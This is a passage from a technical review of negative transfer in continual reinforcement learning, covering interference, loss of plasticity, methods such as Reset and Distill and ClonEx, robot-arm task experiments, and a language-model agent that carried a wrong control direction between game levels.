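Checking the accuracy of the transferred values cannot replace these measures. If the true values in cell 3 of the corridor are 0.81 for left and 0.90 for right, estimates of 0.51 and 0.60 are far too low but still lead the agent to the better action, while estimates of 0.87 and 0.86 are close but lead it to the worse one. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) reports that a lower average error in the Q-values did not guarantee a better policy. When the agent used data from every available source, its policy was clearly worse than one learned from the new task's data alone in 8 to 21 of 30 runs, depending on the sample size. With selective transfer,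 this happened in 0 to 8 runs. Even at a sample size where no selective run was clearly worse, about one in six was slightly worse, so the count also depends on how large a loss the researcher counts as harm.

### Baselines and controls

The agent that learns from scratch needs the same search for good learning rates and exploration settings as the agent that reuses old knowledge. Otherwise the gain may come from tuning rather than reuse. Meinert and colleagues point out that researchers often tune settings on the whole sequence of tasks, which leaks information about later tasks that an agent could not have if it goes through the sequence only once. Tuning on some sequences and reporting results on others avoids this.

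Another control is to train the agent first on an unrelated task. A robot that has learned any task can already move its arm, and that may speed up the next task. Wołczyk and colleagues measured forward transfer between ten simulated robot-arm tasks in all 100 ordered pairs, including each task followed by itself. The result depended more on which task came second than on which came first. A large gain on one new task may therefore mean only that almost any practice helps with it. To show that a particular old task was useful, a researcher has to show that it helped more than other tasks did.

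The same experiments tested each reused part separately. The agents learned by soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network, the critic, estimates Q-values and another, the actor, chooses actions. They normally begin a task with 10,000 random steps to collect data. The researchers kept the critic, kept the actor, or let the old policy choose the first 10,000 steps, and started everything else afresh:

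| What the agent kept | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Old policy, for exploration only | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |

The effect on the remaining pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. The gains from the three parts add up to the combined gain, so the parts seem to help independently. The critic helped only because it could keep changing. When the researchers froze all of it except the last layer, average transfer fell to −1.29 and all 100 pairs got worse. In image recognition, by contrast, reusing frozen layers often works well.

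Earlier policies thus help partly by collecting better data. This effect was larger in longer sequences, where the agent tried all its earlier policies at the start of each task and explored with the best one. Adding this step to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, raised forward transfer from 0.03 to 0.25 over ten tasks, and from −0.14 to 0.28 when the agent went through the same ten tasks twice. The step made almost no difference to PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task. Taylor and Stone asked in 2009 for experiments that separate better exploration from better internal representations, because both produce a steeper learning curve.

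If the agent starts from a policy that already works to some degree, the unchanged policy is another baseline. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) trains a small network to adjust the actions of a fixed robot policy. After training on two tasks, three versions of this network raised success on those tasks from 18% to between 87% and 93.5%. On 18 other tasks, where the unchanged policy succeeded about 23% of the time, the three versions succeeded 5.4%, 19.7% and 1.0% of the time. The first version turned 4.1% of attempts from failure to success and 21.6% from success to failure. Training on 16 tasks, and then on 112, reduced the harm and turned more failures into successes.

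### Old values that steer the agent away

Three mechanisms cause much of the harm, and they need different repairs. The most direct is that old values steer the agent away from the new reward, as in the forked passage that Lecarpentier and colleagues analyse. Taylor and Stone describe a similar hallway that ends in a choice between two rooms. The best action differs between the old and new tasks in only one state, so a similarity measure that counts differing states would rate the tasks as almost identical.

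The sign of this problem is that the agent's records don't include the event that would earn the new reward, so more training on those records cannot help. If the agent starts learning again when given more random actions or high starting values, the old values were the cause.

Robots can show a milder form of this problem. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), earlier practice usually sped up learning but worked less well for some tasks where an arm had to grasp and place an object near an obstacle. The paper suggests that the arm had learned to reach in open space and so kept trying approaches that led to collisions.

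### One state, two right answers

An agent that learns both "coffee" and "mail" should step right from cell 3 for one task and left for the other. If its network sees only the cell number, whichever step it prefers is wrong for one of the tasks. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues call this *interference* in *Same State, Different Task* (2021) and distinguish it from forgetting, in which new training overwrites an ability that the network had room to keep. More memory can't fix interference, because the network would still have to give two different outputs for the same input.

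In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits. The first task was to name the top digit, and the second was to name the bottom one. A network with a single output layer lost almost all its ability on the first task after learning the second, even with established methods for preventing forgetting. A network with a separate output layer, or *head*, for each task could still do both.

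Replaying old experience does not solve the problem either, because the stored data pairs the same state and action with different rewards. Kessler and colleagues therefore clear this data at each new task and give each task its own output head on top of shared layers. When the agent faces an unidentified task, it tries the heads and increasingly uses those that get the most reward. In some tests on unseen tasks, this agent succeeded up to six times as often as one that relied on replay.

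To detect interference, one can train a network on both tasks together, once with a label that names the task and once without. If only the version without the label fails, the tasks conflict. Giving each task a separate head can help, but Meinert and colleagues note that the network then grows with every task, and in Banyan separate heads made matters worse.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity. After long training it adapts more slowly than a fresh network would, even if nothing it has learned conflicts with the new task. Researchers look for this loss inside the network, for example by counting *dormant* units, which hardly respond to any input. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that many such measurements correlate with plasticity loss but that its causes remain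 unclear. In their experiments with PPO, the amount of randomness in the agent's actions significantly affected plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) uses performance as the test, on the grounds that nobody has found the underlying cause.

The clearest test is to introduce the same new task at later and later points in an agent's training, as Meinert and colleagues recommend. If the agent learns the task more slowly each time, and a fresh network doesn't, the agent has lost plasticity. Common remedies include resetting little-used units or the whole network, adding new weights, changing the optimiser, and rescaling the signals between layers (*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, 2026).

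These remedies do not suit every case of slow learning. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents on three simulated control tasks. Remedies for lost plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. Resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales signals. In the most difficult settings, however, the main problem was unstable value estimates.

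Abrupt changes of task may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that blending one task gradually into the next greatly reduces it. Someone who controls the task sequence can do this when the tasks differ in a parameter, but tasks that differ in structure, such as "coffee and mail" and "coffee or mail", have no obvious halfway point.

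### Robot tasks that harm each other

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2025 as *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*) found that the harm from earlier training depends on its content, not just its amount. Agents learned robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark for 3 million steps each. Pushing an object around a wall and closing a window were both easy to learn from scratch. But after learning to sweep an object into a hole, agents trained with SAC or PPO completely failed to learn the pushing task. They then did much better on the window task, which a general loss of plasticity would not predict.

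Inside the networks, the number of dormant units suggested lost plasticity, but two other indicators suggested the opposite. Four remedies for lost plasticity, each aimed at a different indicator, left success on the pushing task far below what learning from scratch achieved.

To see which tasks harm each other, the researchers selected 24 tasks that agents learn almost perfectly from scratch, sorted them into eight groups by name, and ran 780 experiments with two tasks in a row. PPO generally suffered more than SAC. With SAC, the groups behaved differently:

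| Group | As the first task | As the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | Rarely harmed the next task | Rarely suffered |
| Push | Did little harm to the next task | Often suffered |
| Sweep | Harmed the next task | Suffered |

Whether a task causes or suffers harm thus depends on its place in the order. For example, "push" tasks do no harm in one position but are vulnerable to it in the other. These groups are rough, because tasks whose names start with the same word can still be quite different.

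To prevent harm from earlier tasks, Reset and Distill gives the learner fresh random weights for each new task. When the learner has finished, a second network, which never interacts with the environment, learns to copy its action probabilities. This is called *distillation*. The second network also trains on a small store of states and action probabilities from earlier tasks, so it keeps the old skills.

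The researchers tested the method on a "hard" sequence of eight tasks, in which six of the seven transitions had caused harm in the two-task experiments. They measured transfer as success on a task right after training on it, minus success when trained on that task from scratch. They measured forgetting as the later drop in success on earlier tasks.

| Method | SAC: transfer | SAC: forgetting | PPO: transfer | PPO: forgetting |
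|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training the same network | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.62 | 0.33 |
| EWC | −0.46 | 0.51 | −0.68 | 0.28 |
| ClonEx | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.61 | 0.04 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Wołczyk and colleagues used their own findings to build ClonEx, which trains the agent to keep imitating its earlier policies and, with SAC, explores with the best of them. (With PPO, the comparison used only the imitation.) ClonEx forgot almost nothing, but it was still about half as successful on new tasks as an agent trained from scratch. Methods against forgetting preserve what a network does on old tasks, but the harm comes from the old weights' influence on new learning, which these methods don't remove. An agent can also show little forgetting because it never learned some of the tasks. When the same network simply continued training, PPO forgot less than SAC, but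 it had also learned fewer of the tasks.

ClonEx had done much better in experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, with forward transfer of 0.54 over 20 tasks. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measured transfer. Ahn and colleagues chose tasks on which learning from scratch ends near 100% success, so their measure can show harm but hardly any benefit. Wołczyk and colleagues trained for 1 million steps per task and counted faster learning as a benefit. Their critic also had a separate output layer for each task. When the tasks shared one layer, the number of harmed pairs rose from 5 to 19. The two sets of results are compatible, because reuse can speed up learning on many pairs of tasks and prevent it on a few, and a sequence made up of those few will show severe harm.

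Resetting works only if it is complete. Ahn and colleagues also tested Progress and Compress, an older method that feeds features from earlier tasks into the learner of the new one. When they reset the learner but kept this connection, the agent still struggled with the pushing task, but it learned the task without the connection.

Reset and Distill protects old skills and prevents harmful transfer, but by design it needs as much training on each new task as learning from scratch. Ahn and colleagues list the lack of positive transfer as a limitation. The method also requires knowing when a new task begins.

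### A direction that changed between levels

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent whose old knowledge is readable. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few unexplained actions, and learns only from how the grid changes and whether the score rises. Each game has several levels with different layouts and sometimes different goals. The agent is a language model with fixed weights that writes scripts and notes. These files and a complete log of the game are its only memory. The agent does no reinforcement learning, but it also has to decide what to carry over.

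In the game m0r0, the player brings two markers together using a mirrored control. The correct direction reversed from level 4 to level 5, and again from level 5 to level 6. All three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5, where it failed. Checking the level 4 log could not have revealed the mistake, because the direction was correct there.

Two runs repaired the script by turning its fixed direction into a parameter that had to be set each time the script ran. At level 6 they tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The third run instead changed the stored value, carried the new value into level 6, failed again, and changed it back. All three runs recorded the direction in their notes as a fact about each level, and none noted that it had to be found again for each new level.

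The third run still cleared all 183 levels and had the highest overall score of the three, so the repeated mistake did little harm. The finding also comes from one game, though Wu and colleagues saw similar errors with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. In one game that model played, a script for level 2 took the step size as a parameter, but the rewritten script for level 3 hard-coded it.

The agent usually separated what was general from what was not. In the game su15, its simulator for level 6 kept five functions from level 5 that described the rules of the game and replaced four that described such things as the pieces on the board and the winning condition. Across seven runs with three models, the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. It could do so because it could use the log to work out again anything it had discarded.

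A table of Q-values has the same weakness as the fixed direction. The values for "coffee" are based on the machine being in cell 5, but the table doesn't record this. A value function that takes the goal as an input, such as the extended values of the Boolean task algebra, doesn't fix the machine's location.

### Deciding what to keep

Before reusing old knowledge, it helps to list the assumptions behind it: where the goals are, which way the controls work, what order the steps come in, and what ends an episode. Any assumption that may no longer hold and is easy to check is worth testing, as when the two runs tried both directions in m0r0. If there is a formula for the new task, one can first compare it with the stored skills, which is how SOPGOL decides whether the agent needs a new skill.

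The next step is to run the old policy on the new task without any learning, and to run a random policy for comparison. If their success rates are 40% and 5%, twenty episodes of each would give about eight successes and one, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The record of what each policy did matters as much as its score. In the corridor, the mail policy earns nothing on the coffee task, and a random policy may also earn nothing in a few short episodes, but the record can show that the random policy sometimes goes right while the mail policy never does.

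A general score of task similarity is a poor replacement for such a trial, as the hallway with two rooms shows. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis (Graham, 2023), also found no significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting in small navigation tasks, although the results varied a lot. Guarantees against negative transfer, such as the one for Lipschitz RMax, apply only when their assumptions hold.

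During training, a second agent that learns from scratch on part of the budget shows whether to continue with reuse. Suppose the second agent gets one step in five. In the example at the start of this section, the agent with reuse then reaches 80% success after 75,000 total steps, still sooner than the 100,000 steps of learning from scratch. Now suppose the agent with reuse stays at its initial 40%. After 100,000 total steps, the second agent has had only 20,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, but it has gained 15 points while the agent with reuse has gained none. The agent with reuse still scores higher because of its head start, so the decision to stop reuse should depend on progress as well as the current score.

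The review *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some methods that learn when to stop following an old policy. It also concludes that the papers it covers do not support the claim that transfer always helps.

Stopping reuse doesn't require discarding the old knowledge. What to keep depends on the cause of the harm:

- If old values keep the agent away from the new reward, reset the values and explore more widely. The old policy can still supply some of the early data, provided that it reaches useful places. In the experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, keeping only this part harmed 9 pairs in 100.
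- If the tasks need different actions in the same state, keep both policies and give the network the task as an input, or a separate head for each task.
- If the network has stopped learning, save its policy, train a fresh network on the new task, and combine the two by distillation.
- If one fact has changed, such as a direction or a position, estimate that fact again and leave the rest alone.

With any of these repairs, the agent also needs to be tested on its old tasks throughout training, not just at the end. Meinert and colleagues describe a *stability gap*, in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply when new training begins and later partly recovers. A test at the end may miss this drop, which matters if the agent has to keep performing its old tasks during training.
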